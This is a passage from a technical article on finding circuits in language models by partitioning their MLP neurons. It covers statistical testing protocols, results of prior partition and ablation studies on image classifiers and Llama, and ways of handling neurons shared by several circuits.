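The Bonferroni correction, which *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses when testing many edges, would require a probability of 0.05/10,000 for each block, which would take 199,999 shuffles. The correction limits the chance of even one false result, which is stricter than a map needs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false results among the blocks that pass. If 1,000 blocks beat all 199 shuffled versions, about 50 of them (5%) could have done so by luck, and the procedure accepts all 1,000. If only 100 do,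 as many as half could have done so by luck, and the procedure accepts none without more shuffles.

### A protocol

The procedure below combines these tests for a partition of Llama's MLP neurons into about 10,000 blocks. The sample sizes are proposals unless a published study is cited beside them.

1. Divide the prompts into three sets before building the graph: one for the graph, one for choosing the number of blocks and other settings, and one for the tests. Shilov and colleagues tested their groups on about ten million prompts that they had not used to build the graph. They also checked that the graph's own prompts would have led them to the same values of γ.

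2. For each block, draw 1,000 test prompts on which at least one of its neurons ranks among the five most important in its layer, and another 1,000 at random. The share of prompts on which a block passes will then be accurate to about three percentage points. Record blocks with fewer than 100 prompts of the first kind as untested. Shilov and colleagues choose prompts by the first rule, and the random sample is an addition.

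3. Measure necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity on the first 1,000 prompts, with zeros and again with averages. Measure necessity on the random prompts as well, to see whether the block matters everywhere. Shilov and colleagues have carried out all three tests with zeros, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* has compared zeros with averages for the removal of circuits. Nobody appears to have combined them for a whole partition.

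4. Repeat the three tests with zeros on 199 shuffled versions of the partition, choosing prompts for the shuffled blocks by the same rule, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%. If each block has one fixed set of layers, this takes about six billion ablations at the last token, or some 53 GPU-hours by the same arithmetic as before. A shuffled baseline for the groups as a whole exists in published work, but a separate comparison for each block is a proposal.

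5. For the blocks that pass, keep different subsets of their neurons on 100 prompts. Try every subset for blocks of up to nine neurons, which means at most 512, and 512 random subsets for larger ones. Shilov and colleagues have published complete subset tests for four groups of six to nine neurons. The random subsets are a proposal.

6. Silence the connections between blocks on 10,000 prompts, first for single blocks, then for a random tenth of them and then for all. Do the same for 19 shuffled partitions. If the real partition does less damage than all 19, the probability of this happening by chance is 5%. Researchers have long ablated individual connections, but applying this to the boundaries of a partition is a proposal.

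7. Remove random combinations of blocks on 1,000 prompts, with 500 combinations per prompt, and retest the 1,000 pairs with the strongest apparent interactions on 1,000 new prompts. Published studies have removed combinations of attention heads and of neurons within a group. Doing so with the blocks of a whole partition is a proposal.

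## What have partitions of real networks revealed?

Nobody has carried out such a protocol in full, but researchers have been partitioning neural networks and ablating the resulting blocks since 2021. They began with image classifiers and later moved to language models. The blocks usually do better than random groups of neurons, though sometimes only slightly.

### Image classifiers

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for blocks using only the network's weights. They connected neurons in adjacent layers with edges whose strength was the absolute value of the weight between them. They then used spectral clustering to look for a partition with a low normalised cut. The normalised cut divided by the number of blocks is the average share of a block's connection weight that leads to other blocks. Spectral clustering computes a few eigenvectors of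 a matrix derived from the graph, uses them to give each neuron a short list of coordinates, and groups neurons with similar coordinates.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify handwritten digits. They used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and then gradually pruned (removed) 90% of the weights. When the networks were divided into ten blocks, an average of 67% of a block's connection weight led out of it. Shuffling the weights within each layer raised this to 74%. All ten networks had a lower normalised cut than every one of their 320 shuffled versions, so the difference is real. But with two thirds of their weight leading outside, the blocks were still far more connected to each other than the modules of a chip are.

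Pruning also helped the networks divide into blocks. In smaller, unpruned digit classifiers, 83.5% of the weight left each block, compared with 83.6% after shuffling, and only two of the ten had less weight leaving their blocks than all 50 of their shuffled versions. Most language models are also unpruned.

The number of blocks also mattered. When Filan and colleagues divided the digit classifiers into two blocks instead of ten, none differed significantly from its shuffled versions. Recursive bisection starts with a two-way split, so it may have little structure to guide that first step, where mistakes do the most harm.

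Larger networks trained on everyday photographs were more separable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Shuffling keeps each layer's weights but changes each neuron's total connection weight, so a few strongly connected neurons might explain part of the difference.

The task had some influence on the structure. In one dataset, each image contained two different digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A network could do much of this work separately for each half of the image. Compared with their shuffled versions, networks trained on this task were more separable than networks that saw two digits of the same class and only had to name it, but their normalised cuts were no lower in absolute terms.

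A low cut doesn't show what a block does, so in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ablated the clusters. They divided each network into 16 or 32 clusters, split every cluster by layer, and measured how much accuracy the network lost without each piece. For comparison, they ablated 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

They ranked each piece among its random groups and combined the ranks into a score. The score averages 0.98 by chance and rises when many pieces do more damage than nearly all their random groups. The scores were between 1.10 and 2.54 for every network and clustering method, so the partitions picked out some unusually important groups.

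The typical piece often did little or no more damage than a random group. On a measure that equals 1 when a piece does as much damage as the average random group, the pieces averaged 1.21 in VGG-16, a network trained on photographs, but 0.68 in a similar network trained on much smaller pictures. The pieces also did not specialise in particular classes of image, since the gap between the most and least affected class was on average smaller than for random groups.

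Hod and colleagues also built graphs from the correlations between neurons' activations, but these didn't give clearly better clusters than graphs built from the weights. They ablated each cluster one layer at a time, so their results don't show whether its parts work together across layers, as the parts of a circuit would.

### METIS on a language model

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried to make language models faster by partitioning their neurons with Karypis and Kumar's multilevel algorithm, the method behind METIS. In T5, a family of models from Google, most neurons output zero on any given input, so a program that could predict which ones would be active could skip the rest. The researchers aimed to put neurons that are active together into the same block, turning each MLP layer into a mixture of experts.

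Each layer was a separate graph. The edge between neurons n and m had the weight

Σ_x h_n(x) h_m(x),

where the sum runs over the inputs x on which both are active. The algorithm divided each layer into blocks of exactly 32 neurons by repeated bisection. The equal sizes had a practical purpose, since equal blocks are easier to run in parallel. T5-Large, which has 700 million parameters and 4,096 neurons per layer, had 128 blocks in each layer.

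Zhang and colleagues then kept only 20% of the blocks in each layer, choosing them separately for every input. The table gives the accuracy on three tasks. "Most active" means they ran the whole layer and chose the blocks with the highest total activation. "Predicted" means they used a small trained network to estimate beforehand which blocks would be best.

| Blocks | Choice of blocks | Judging sentiment | Comparing two sentences | Reading comprehension |
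|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Random | Most active | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |
| Multilevel partition | Most active | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Random | Predicted | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Multilevel partition | Predicted | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |

The partition beat random blocks in every comparison, but random blocks also did well when the researchers chose the most active ones. On 90% of inputs, fewer than 5% of T5-Large's neurons were active, so keeping 20% leaves room for many that aren't needed. The partition helped more when the program had to predict which blocks to keep. Even then, a simpler method that grouped neurons with similar input weights into equal-sized blocks did about as well, scoring 78.7% on reading comprehension.

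On the sentiment task, in every layer of the decoder (the half of the model that generates the answer), fewer than 0.1% of the edges ran between blocks. That would be a very clean partition, but the answer is a single word, so very few decoder neurons may have been active.

This is the closest precedent for using a METIS-type partitioner to find circuits, but it differs from global circuit discovery in three important ways. Each block lies within a single layer. The test keeps about 26 blocks per layer at once, so it doesn't show what any single block does. The edges record which neurons are active together, whether or not they affect the output. No published study appears to have run such a partitioner on the attribution graph of a whole language model and tested the blocks by ablation.

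### Ten million prompts

Shilov and colleagues carried out the largest search for circuits across a whole model so far, on Llama-3.1-8B. Half of their ten million prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. They added about 470,000 others, including code, quiz questions and text in French, German, Spanish and Russian.

They built their co-occurrence graph from the five most important neurons in each of the first 30 layers and ran Leiden on it with six values of γ. They left out the last two layers, where many neurons seemed to share influence even on a single prompt. After partitioning, they removed the 17 neurons that are important nearly everywhere and discarded groups of more than 128 neurons.

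The remaining groups were tested on about 8.9 million new prompts. A prompt counts as "explained" if at least one group passes the three ablation tests in at least one layer. Such a group accounts only for what the tested layers contribute to the prediction.

| Partitions used | Neurons per group | Layers that one group must explain | Prompts explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single one (γ = 256) | Up to 128 | At least 1 | 5.74% |
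| Best two (γ = 128 and 512) | Up to 128 | At least 1 | 8.13% |
| Six | Up to 128 | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| Six | Up to 128 | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| Six | Up to 128 | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| Six | Up to 16 | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| Six | Up to 16 | At least 8 | 2.5% |

Many of the groups that pass explain several layers. But the table implies that, averaged over all prompts, the best single group explains between 0.6 and 1.6 of the 30 layers. This average does not count other layers of the same prompt that separate groups could explain.

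Six partitions combined had nearly twice the coverage of the best single partition. A chip-design partitioner that divided the same graph once, into blocks of similar size, would probably miss many of these groups too.

Some prompts would count as explained even if the groups were meaningless. To measure how many, Shilov and colleagues repeated the search with one million prompts and compared the groups with shuffled versions. The real groups explained 9.94% of the test prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%. Chance could produce almost a third of the coverage, presumably because a single influential neuron sometimes accounts for most of its group's effect. The groups that explain the most prompts are much harder to match by chance. At γ = 256, the ten best groups from the main search explained about 1.5% of prompts, while the ten best shuffled groups explained less than 0.2%.

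Results in the smaller search also depended heavily on the edge weights. When the researchers ranked neurons only by the gradient and ignored the size of their activations, coverage fell from 9.94% to 6.31%. When they used only the activations, coverage was between 2.5% and 2.8%, slightly worse than for shuffled groups. So a graph of neurons that are active together may be good enough to speed up a model, as in *MoEfication*, but nearly useless for finding groups that matter to its predictions.

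### What the groups do

At γ = 256, 5,281 groups explained at least ten new prompts each. Shilov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, to assign each of these groups to one of eight classes. For each group, the model received up to 100 of these prompts, along with Llama's predictions before and after ablation.

| Class | Example | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
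| Common phrases | Predicting "each" in "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a word | Making "fraction" less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | Choosing "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Completing a word | Continuing "arch" as "archives" | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Topic | Favouring words about football | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Adding two numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
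| Other | – | 5.3% | 2.5% |

About half of the explained prompts involve common phrases or the suppression of a single word. The grammar class contains few groups, but they apply to many prompts. Retrieval and computation, the class of most interest for studying how a model reasons, covers 2.9% of the explained prompts, or at most about one in 600 of all the prompts tested at this value of γ.

A few groups in this class are fairly sophisticated. The multiplication group works in settings such as explicit products, prime factors and converting kilometres to miles. When Llama should repeat the file name "Delta.exe" from the prompt, ablating the group that copies names changes the prediction from "Delta" to "location".

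The classes also differ in depth. Groups that suppress words lie mostly in the last layers, and those for retrieval and computation are concentrated in layers 17 to 22. Word completion peaks in the first layer and again around layers 15 to 17.

Shilov and colleagues warn that some of the labels may be wrong or too broad, and a group's effect on the next word doesn't show how it produces that effect. The copying group, for instance, may rely on attention heads to find the name, but the researchers did not test this.

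The search is also limited to MLP neurons, so it can't find the attention heads that belong to a circuit. It scores and ablates neurons only at the last token. In "2+5=", it could find neurons that add the numbers at the equals sign, but would miss any that process the 2 and the 5 where they occur. Shilov and colleagues also found that the groups are sensitive to the prompts used for the graph and to the value of γ. The search finds common behaviours more easily than rare ones, which partly explains the prevalence of phrases and grammar.

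### Grouping the parts of a known circuit

Other researchers start from chosen prompts and use clustering to make the resulting circuits easier to understand. *ADAG*, by Arora and colleagues, groups neurons with similar roles.

Their comparison of clustering methods gives some practical support for the normalised cut. Two versions of spectral clustering used the same similarities between neurons. One approximated the normalised cut, which measures a cluster's size by its total connection weight, and the other measured size by the number of neurons. With 64 clusters, the standard deviation of cluster size was 0.39 times the average for the normalised version and 3.05 times for the other. Almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had opposite effects on every output in the normalised version, compared with 11.7% of pairs in the other. The normalised cut thus kept the clusters reasonably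 balanced without a strict limit on their size, though someone still had to choose the number of clusters.

The clusters can strongly affect behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give harmful medical advice, along with 150 variants of it. They divided the neurons into 20 clusters and either switched off each cluster or doubled its activations. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful. Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and switching off another cluster, of 51 neurons, reduced it to zero. Switching off the "pills" cluster also made 21% of the answers incoherent, up from 5%, so it did more than remove a safeguard. Random groups of 13 equally influential neurons would be a useful control for this result, as they were for Llama's other groups.

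In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) ignored the connections entirely. They gave a language model a written description of each feature in a graph and asked it to group the features by meaning. They tested this on Gemma-2-2B with 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as recalling Texas to find the capital of the state containing Dallas. On 97 of them, the language model produced a group for that step. Suppressing this group made the right answer less likely.

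To test whether the groups made sense, Patel and colleagues showed a language model a summary of a group and ten features, one of which belonged to it. The model picked the right feature in 81% to 93% of cases, depending on how many features the method had grouped. It was right in 22% of cases for random groups and 67% for groups made by people. The test favours the method, because it relies on the same kind of descriptions that were used to form the groups. The groups are easy to understand, but features with similar meanings may have unrelated functions, and a computation usually needs features with different meanings.

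### Looking for parts that several tasks share

*Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) looks for small modules that a model uses for more than one task. Its method, ModCirc, first finds a circuit for each task by taking the ten units with the largest estimated effects in each layer. It then intersects the circuits in pairs and divides the shared parts into modules. It trains a graph neural network (a network that makes predictions about nodes from their connections) to move units between modules. It rewards the network when the units in a module are close together and have similar activations, and when one module's output carries information about the next module's output.

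He and colleagues used ModCirc to find modules in Med-LLaMA, a model with eight billion parameters, on four medical tasks, then tested the modules on four others. On average, a module appeared in the circuits for 32% to 37% of the test tasks, or about 1.3 to 1.5 of the four. Modules from simpler methods, including random selection, reached at most 21%. However, ModCirc's modules were only about as consistent in function across tasks as those from the other methods, and their outputs were not clearly more informative about one another.

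This result came mainly from intersecting good circuits, and the trained partitioner contributed little. Without the partitioner, the modules for one test task were just as reusable, and their consistency fell only from 0.33 to 0.31. Starting from randomly chosen circuits, by contrast, lowered reusability from 0.34 to 0.20.

When applied to GPT-2 Small, ModCirc produced modules that contained 23 of the 25 components in a circuit researchers had found by hand for sentences with two names. ModCirc had not seen this task when it learned to partition. The result doesn't show how many unnecessary components the modules include, and none of the criteria for a good module involves ablating the whole module.

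### Grouping prompts instead of units

Rai and colleagues partition the data instead of the model. Their method computes an attribution score for every connection on every prompt and keeps the strongest connections that together make up 99% of the total. It then compresses each prompt's pattern to 20 numbers and uses k-means to sort the prompts into clusters. An ordinary circuit search then finds one circuit for each cluster. As a control, they also sort the prompts at random.

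When the data came from two tasks, the method separated them perfectly in all three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2 Small, it found seven clusters, none of which mixed the two tasks. Each cluster's circuit was faithful mainly on prompts from its own task, while circuits from random clusters were about equally faithful on both.

Separating mechanisms within one task was harder. Rai and colleagues had found seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The method put the two variants in different clusters for all seven pairs, although the researchers had set the number of clusters. In four of the seven, the circuits then divided clearly between the variants, compared with two of the seven for random clusters. For the other 129 pairs, where at least one circuit worked on both variants, the method was not consistently better than random sorting.

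Unlike a partition of units, this approach can include a unit in every circuit that uses it. But it finds only mechanisms that occur in the chosen data, and it doesn't divide the model into parts.

### Why is coverage so low?

About nine in ten of the prompts that Shilov and colleagues tested remain unexplained. The search may have missed many circuits, or much of the computation may not separate into small groups of neurons. Some evidence supports each explanation.

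The search misses some neurons. Earlier researchers had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers. When Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's neurons by average attribution on addition problems, only 17 of the 28 were among the top 40. Their example of an addition group has eight neurons across layers 18 and 19, so it includes at most eight of the 28. The group still passes the ablation tests, perhaps because the mechanism has some redundancy, but a group that passes is evidently not always a complete circuit.

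Keeping only five neurons per layer also makes mechanisms with many small contributors harder to find. If 50 neurons in a layer contribute almost equally, small differences decide which five are kept. If the choice were random, any given pair would appear together on only about 0.8% of the relevant prompts, so the search would need many examples to link them.

Other prompts may be unexplained because of the layer necessity test. If attention heads or later layers can make the prediction without the MLPs in the tested layers, every group in those layers will fail. These failures don't show whether the MLPs contain small circuits, so it would help to report coverage only for prompts on which at least one tested set of layers is necessary.

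More searching of the same kind also seems unlikely to raise coverage much, though it could discover many rare circuits. Going from six values of γ to 14 raised coverage only from 10.28% to 10.37%. The search with ten million prompts reached 10.3%, compared with 9.94% for the search with one million, although the two used somewhat different test prompts. Coverage depends mostly on common behaviours. A thousand circuits that each apply to one prompt in 100,000 would add at most one percentage point.

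The behaviours found fit the view that only some computations are compact. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model may use a few dedicated neurons for tasks that are frequent and have precise answers, such as closing a parenthesis, because this reduces interference from other functions. Less frequent or less exact computations would then share neurons with many others. Shilov and colleagues did not test this, and the method's bias towards common behaviours would produce the same pattern.

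Results from image classifiers also suggest that training by itself produces only weak separation. Filan and colleagues increased the separation by adding a training penalty that favoured separable weights. In small pruned networks divided into 12 blocks, this reduced the normalised cut from 7.11 to 5.51, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so there is no strong reason to expect a language model to be as separable as it could be.

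A third possibility is that most prompts have small circuits, but few of these circuits recur across prompts. According to Shilov and colleagues, earlier work had shown that a small group of neurons can often account for a model's computation on a single prompt, but it was unclear whether the same groups appear on other prompts. If each prompt uses its own combination of neurons, no algorithm can find a partition of the whole model that represents those combinations.

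An experiment that needs fairly little compute could help separate these possibilities. For each unexplained prompt, researchers could rank the neurons in the first 30 layers by attribution, keep the highest-ranked ones and ablate the rest. A binary search would take about 19 model runs per prompt to find roughly how many neurons they must keep to hold the KL divergence below 0.2. If 50 neurons were usually enough and the same ones recurred across prompts, the search for partitions must have missed these prompts' circuits. If 50 were enough but the neurons differed from prompt to prompt, the model would have small circuits but few reusable ones. If most prompts needed tens of thousands of neurons, no partition into small blocks could explain them, at least with neurons as the units.

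## What if a unit belongs to several circuits?

A partition puts each unit in exactly one block, but a model can use the same unit in several computations. For example, Shilov and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-8B also uses the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 to answer questions about hours, weekdays and months.

Suppose unit s adds two numbers and belongs to two circuits. In the first, unit a passes s the numbers in a sum, and b writes the result. In the second, c passes s a month and a number of months to add, and d writes the resulting month's name. Within each circuit, all three units have edges of weight 1 to one another. A partition that keeps the two circuits apart can't group s with both. Grouping it with either one, as {a, b, s} and {c, d} or as {a, b} and {s, c, d}, cuts two edges. Giving s its own block cuts four.

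Ablation then gives misleading results. With the first partition, {c, d} fails the sufficiency test because neither unit can add. Ablating {a, b, s} stops the model from answering either kind of question, so that block seems to handle months as well as sums.

Even a little sharing can break up many circuits. Suppose each unit of a circuit has a one in ten chance of belonging to a second circuit, and the partitioner is equally likely to assign a shared unit to either one. A circuit of 10 units then keeps all its units 60% of the time, and a circuit of 50 only 8%. Some circuits would still work after losing a unit. The group for "an" can lose any one of its six neurons, but the group that copies names may fail after losing one.

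A disjoint partition can work better when circuits share a whole group of units. If the 28 addition neurons had strong connections to one another, they could form their own block, like a subroutine in a program. The circuit for months would then consist of two blocks, which researchers could find by testing blocks in combination. A single shared unit is harder to handle because all the connection weight of a one-unit block goes to other blocks.

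### Do most neurons have one job?

Circuits can share a neuron for two reasons. The neuron may do one thing that several circuits need, like s, or it may respond to unrelated concepts. Superposition is the usual explanation for the second case, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the second case can also occur without superposition. For example, two neurons can mix two features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, if one feature raises both neurons and the other raises one and lowers the other.

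For years, most researchers thought that neurons commonly mix concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in that study's small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

Several researchers challenged this view in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated responses turned out to have grown out of one another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

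The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Even if each pole has one job, the neuron as a whole may have two.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide evidence more relevant to partitioning, because they classify neurons by the circuits they take part in. For each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Some had several, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally helps predict "tornado".

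Even a neuron with a single meaning can belong to several circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But one neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel and when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's output has one clear meaning even though the two facts are otherwise unrelated.

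Models also appear to use their neurons quite broadly. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by at most 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000, or 21.5% of the total. The average neuron was therefore kept on about a fifth of tokens, which seems too often for a narrow job such as recognising the Titanic. However, the method selects the most active neurons in each layer, and many of these may contribute very little. Shilov and colleagues use a much stricter criterion, counting a neuron as important only when it is among the top five of 14,336 in its layer. The average neuron meets this criterion on only 0.035% of prompts.

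Both results can be true, because a neuron may have one strong role and many weak ones. Ignoring the weak roles would leave far fewer shared units, but it could hide computations in which thousands of small contributions add up.

Superposition could still affect the connections between neurons even if the neurons have clear roles. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because compressing them everywhere would create too much interference. If so, neurons would be good nodes for the graph, but some of its edges would be misleading.

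### Choosing units that are shared less

Mixed neurons are the easier case, because researchers can split them into several nodes. The method that takes the least work gives each pole its own node. This doubles the number of nodes for Llama-3.1-8B's MLP neurons from 458,752 to 917,504 and needs no extra training. To ablate the positive pole, researchers would change the activation only on tokens where it is positive. Splitting by mode would be finer, with one node for Colorado and another for the rare tornado role, but it would require tracing circuits for every neuron before the search for circuits begins.

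Learned features are another option, but they must be trained and introduce approximation errors, as described earlier. Neurons did as well as features in the circuits that Arora and colleagues compared, so it is unclear whether features would reduce sharing enough to justify these drawbacks.

None of these options solves the problem of reuse. One could split the "John" neuron into a Gospel feature and a password feature, but the graph would then no longer show that both computations rely on the same neuron. Ablating only the Gospel feature would be a more specific test if the features describe the neuron accurately.

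### Copying a unit into both blocks

Chip designers can reduce the number of wires between blocks by logic replication, which means placing a second copy of a component in another block that needs its output. Each block then uses its local copy, so the output wire doesn't have to cross between blocks, but the component's inputs must reach both copies.

In the five-unit example, copying s produces the blocks {a, b, s} and {s, c, d}, and every edge lies inside a block. In larger graphs, copying can avoid cutting many more edges. Suppose a graph of 1,000 nodes consists of two fully connected groups of 600 nodes that share 200. If no block may exceed 600 nodes, every disjoint split into two blocks cuts at least 80,000 edges. Copying the 200 shared nodes into both blocks reduces the cut to zero.

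*Replication in Graph Partitioning and Scheduling Problems* (Papp, Böhnlein and Yzelman, 2026) defines this problem by letting blocks overlap while keeping the balance constraint. Copies count towards the size of a block, so ε = 0.03 allows at most 3% more nodes, or about 13,800 copies for Llama's neurons. An edge has no penalty if its two nodes share at least one block. The penalty for a hyperedge is the smallest number of blocks that together contain all its nodes, minus one.

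Papp and colleagues proved that for any ε between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within any finite factor of the best one unless P = NP. Without copies, algorithms for ordinary graphs can guarantee a factor proportional to log n. The proof concerns whether the cost can be zero. With two blocks, the cost is zero only if the copied nodes form a vertex separator, a set whose removal leaves no edges between the rest of one block and the rest of the other. Deciding whether a small enough separator exists is NP-hard. Even distinguishing a cost of zero from a cost of n^(2−δ) is NP-hard for any δ > 0, although a graph has fewer than n²/2 edges.

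This is a worst-case result, like those for ordinary partitioning, and copies can be very useful in practice. Papp and colleagues used an integer programming solver to find optimal or nearly optimal partitions of hypergraphs from two applications, multiplying sparse matrices and distributing the experts of mixture-of-experts models among devices. Copies reduced the partitioning objective by 17% to 65% on average, depending on the dataset, and in a few cases to zero. These experiments used few blocks. With thousands, even calculating one large hyperedge's contribution to the objective could be difficult, because it requires finding the fewest blocks that cover the hyperedge, a hard problem known as set cover.

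The cost function also doesn't require a copy to have its own inputs, so a partitioner could split any chain without penalty. Suppose a single circuit is a chain in which a feeds s and s feeds b. The blocks {a, s} and {s, b} have a cost of zero, even though the copy of s in the second block receives no input. In the paper's scheduling problem, a processor can run a copy only if it has all the copy's inputs. That rule would be too strict for the adder, since its copy in the month circuit doesn't need the input from a. One compromise is to penalize a copy's missing inputs only on prompts where its block matters.

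Papp and colleagues start from a finished schedule without copies and add a copy wherever it lowers the objective they are minimizing. Researchers could treat a partition of a language model the same way. If unit s sends a total weight of 20 to another block, and a copy there would need inputs of weight 3 from outside that block, adding the copy reduces the weight between blocks by 17. The objective should also include a fixed penalty for each copy. Otherwise, the program could keep copying units and their inputs until each block contained most of the model.

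Copying a shared unit s changes only the graph. The model still has a single s, so ablating it affects both circuits. To test one copy, researchers would have to change only what that copy's block receives from s. For example, with the blocks {a, b, s} and {s, c, d}, they would test the first copy by giving b the average output of s while d receives the real one. For the sufficiency test, they can keep every unit in the block, including s.

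### Partitioning the connections

Another approach puts each connection, rather than each unit, in exactly one block. A unit then belongs to every block that contains one of its connections. In the example, the three connections of each circuit form a block, so s belongs to both blocks.

Standard hypergraph partitioners can do this if each connection becomes a node and each unit becomes a hyperedge containing all its connections. A unit whose connections lie in λ blocks adds λ − 1 to the connectivity metric, so the metric counts the extra copies of units. In this example, the metric is 1 because s has one extra copy. Papp and colleagues' sparse-matrix hypergraphs are similar, with a node for every nonzero entry and a hyperedge for every row and column.

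The main drawback is the size of the hypergraph. With 100 connections per neuron, Llama's graph would become a hypergraph with up to 46 million nodes and 92 million pins, well within the range that researchers have tested with Mt-KaHyPar. With 30 million features and 100 connections per feature, the hypergraph would have up to 3 billion nodes and 6 billion pins, several times beyond that range.

This method can also make a link between circuits look like a shared unit. In the earlier example with groups of five and three nodes, the edge from e to f has to go in one of the two blocks. If it goes in the larger group's block, f belongs to both blocks, although only that edge connects it to the larger group. Researchers could remove such weak memberships afterwards.

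Ablation would have to target connections too. To remove the circuit for sums, one would replace what s receives from a and what b receives from both a and s, while leaving the connections among s, c and d intact. This could damage one circuit without damaging the other, but it is more complicated than setting a few neurons to zero.

### Overlapping groups

Some community-detection methods give each unit a degree of membership in several groups. If F_ic is the membership of unit i in group c, a simple model predicts the weight of the connection between i and j as

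Σ_c F_ic F_jc.

In the example, a and b could have memberships (1, 0), c and d (0, 1), and s (1, 1). The formula then gives 1 for every pair in the same circuit and 0 for pairs such as a and c, which matches the graph exactly.

Letting units belong to several circuits makes the results harder to check. Assigning Llama's neurons to 10,000 groups would involve about 4.6 billion possible memberships, though most should be zero. The method could easily fit noise, so researchers would have to compare the result with results from rewired graphs. Different sets of memberships may also fit equally well. If two circuits share 20 units, one solution may describe two overlapping groups and another three separate ones, with the shared units in their own group.

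An ablation test also requires deciding which units are in a group, and it isn't obvious whether to include a unit whose membership is 0.3. One could add units in order of membership, highest first, until the group passes the sufficiency test, then confirm the result on new prompts. The random groups used for comparison should overlap as much as the real ones, because a group with many widely shared units will probably pass more often.

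Shilov and colleagues suggest overlapping groups as an extension of their method. Their current search allows some overlap because it pools partitions made with six values of γ, so a neuron can belong to up to six groups, but only one for each value. Pooling the partitions also raised coverage.

The five-unit example shows the limits of this. Under the Constant Potts Model, the best partition keeps all five units together when γ is below 1/3. When γ is between 1/3 and 1, splitting them into {a, b, s} and {c, d} ties for best with splitting them into {a, b} and {s, c, d}. Runs with different random seeds could return either partition, so pooling them might recover both circuits. But if the connections from s to a and b were slightly stronger, the best partition would group s with a and b for every γ in that range, and {s, c, d} would never appear as a group.

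Pooling keeps each candidate an ordinary set of units, so the ablation tests stay the same. But it produces more candidates to test, and therefore more chance results. When two groups share units, ablating one can also impair the other, so researchers should ablate the shared and unshared units separately before attributing a separate function to each group.

### Setting hubs aside

Hubs take part in so many computations that copying them into every relevant block would make the blocks harder to tell apart. Chip designers have a similar problem with power and clock signals, which nearly every component needs, so they distribute them through dedicated networks. Almost any division of the chip would cut these networks, so they are little help in deciding which components belong together.

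Shilov and colleagues removed their 17 always-active neurons after partitioning, when these hubs could already have drawn unrelated neurons into the same block. The z-scores in their graph limit this effect. If a hub is important on half of ten million prompts and another neuron on 1,000, both should be important on about 500 of the same prompts by chance. They would need to share about 627 to reach the z-score threshold of 8. A graph of direct influence has no such correction, so removing the hubs before partitioning would be safer.

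Any cutoff for hubs is somewhat arbitrary. A neuron that is important on 19% of prompts would remain in the partition under Shilov and colleagues' rule, although that is over 500 times the average rate. Researchers could rerun the partitioning with several cutoffs and see which blocks change.

If the hubs stay active during ablation, a successful sufficiency test applies to the block and the hubs together. To see how much the block relies on the hubs, researchers could repeat the test with each hub fixed at its average activation. If the block still passes, it needs at most a constant signal from the hubs. If it fails, the hubs supply prompt-specific information and are part of the computation.
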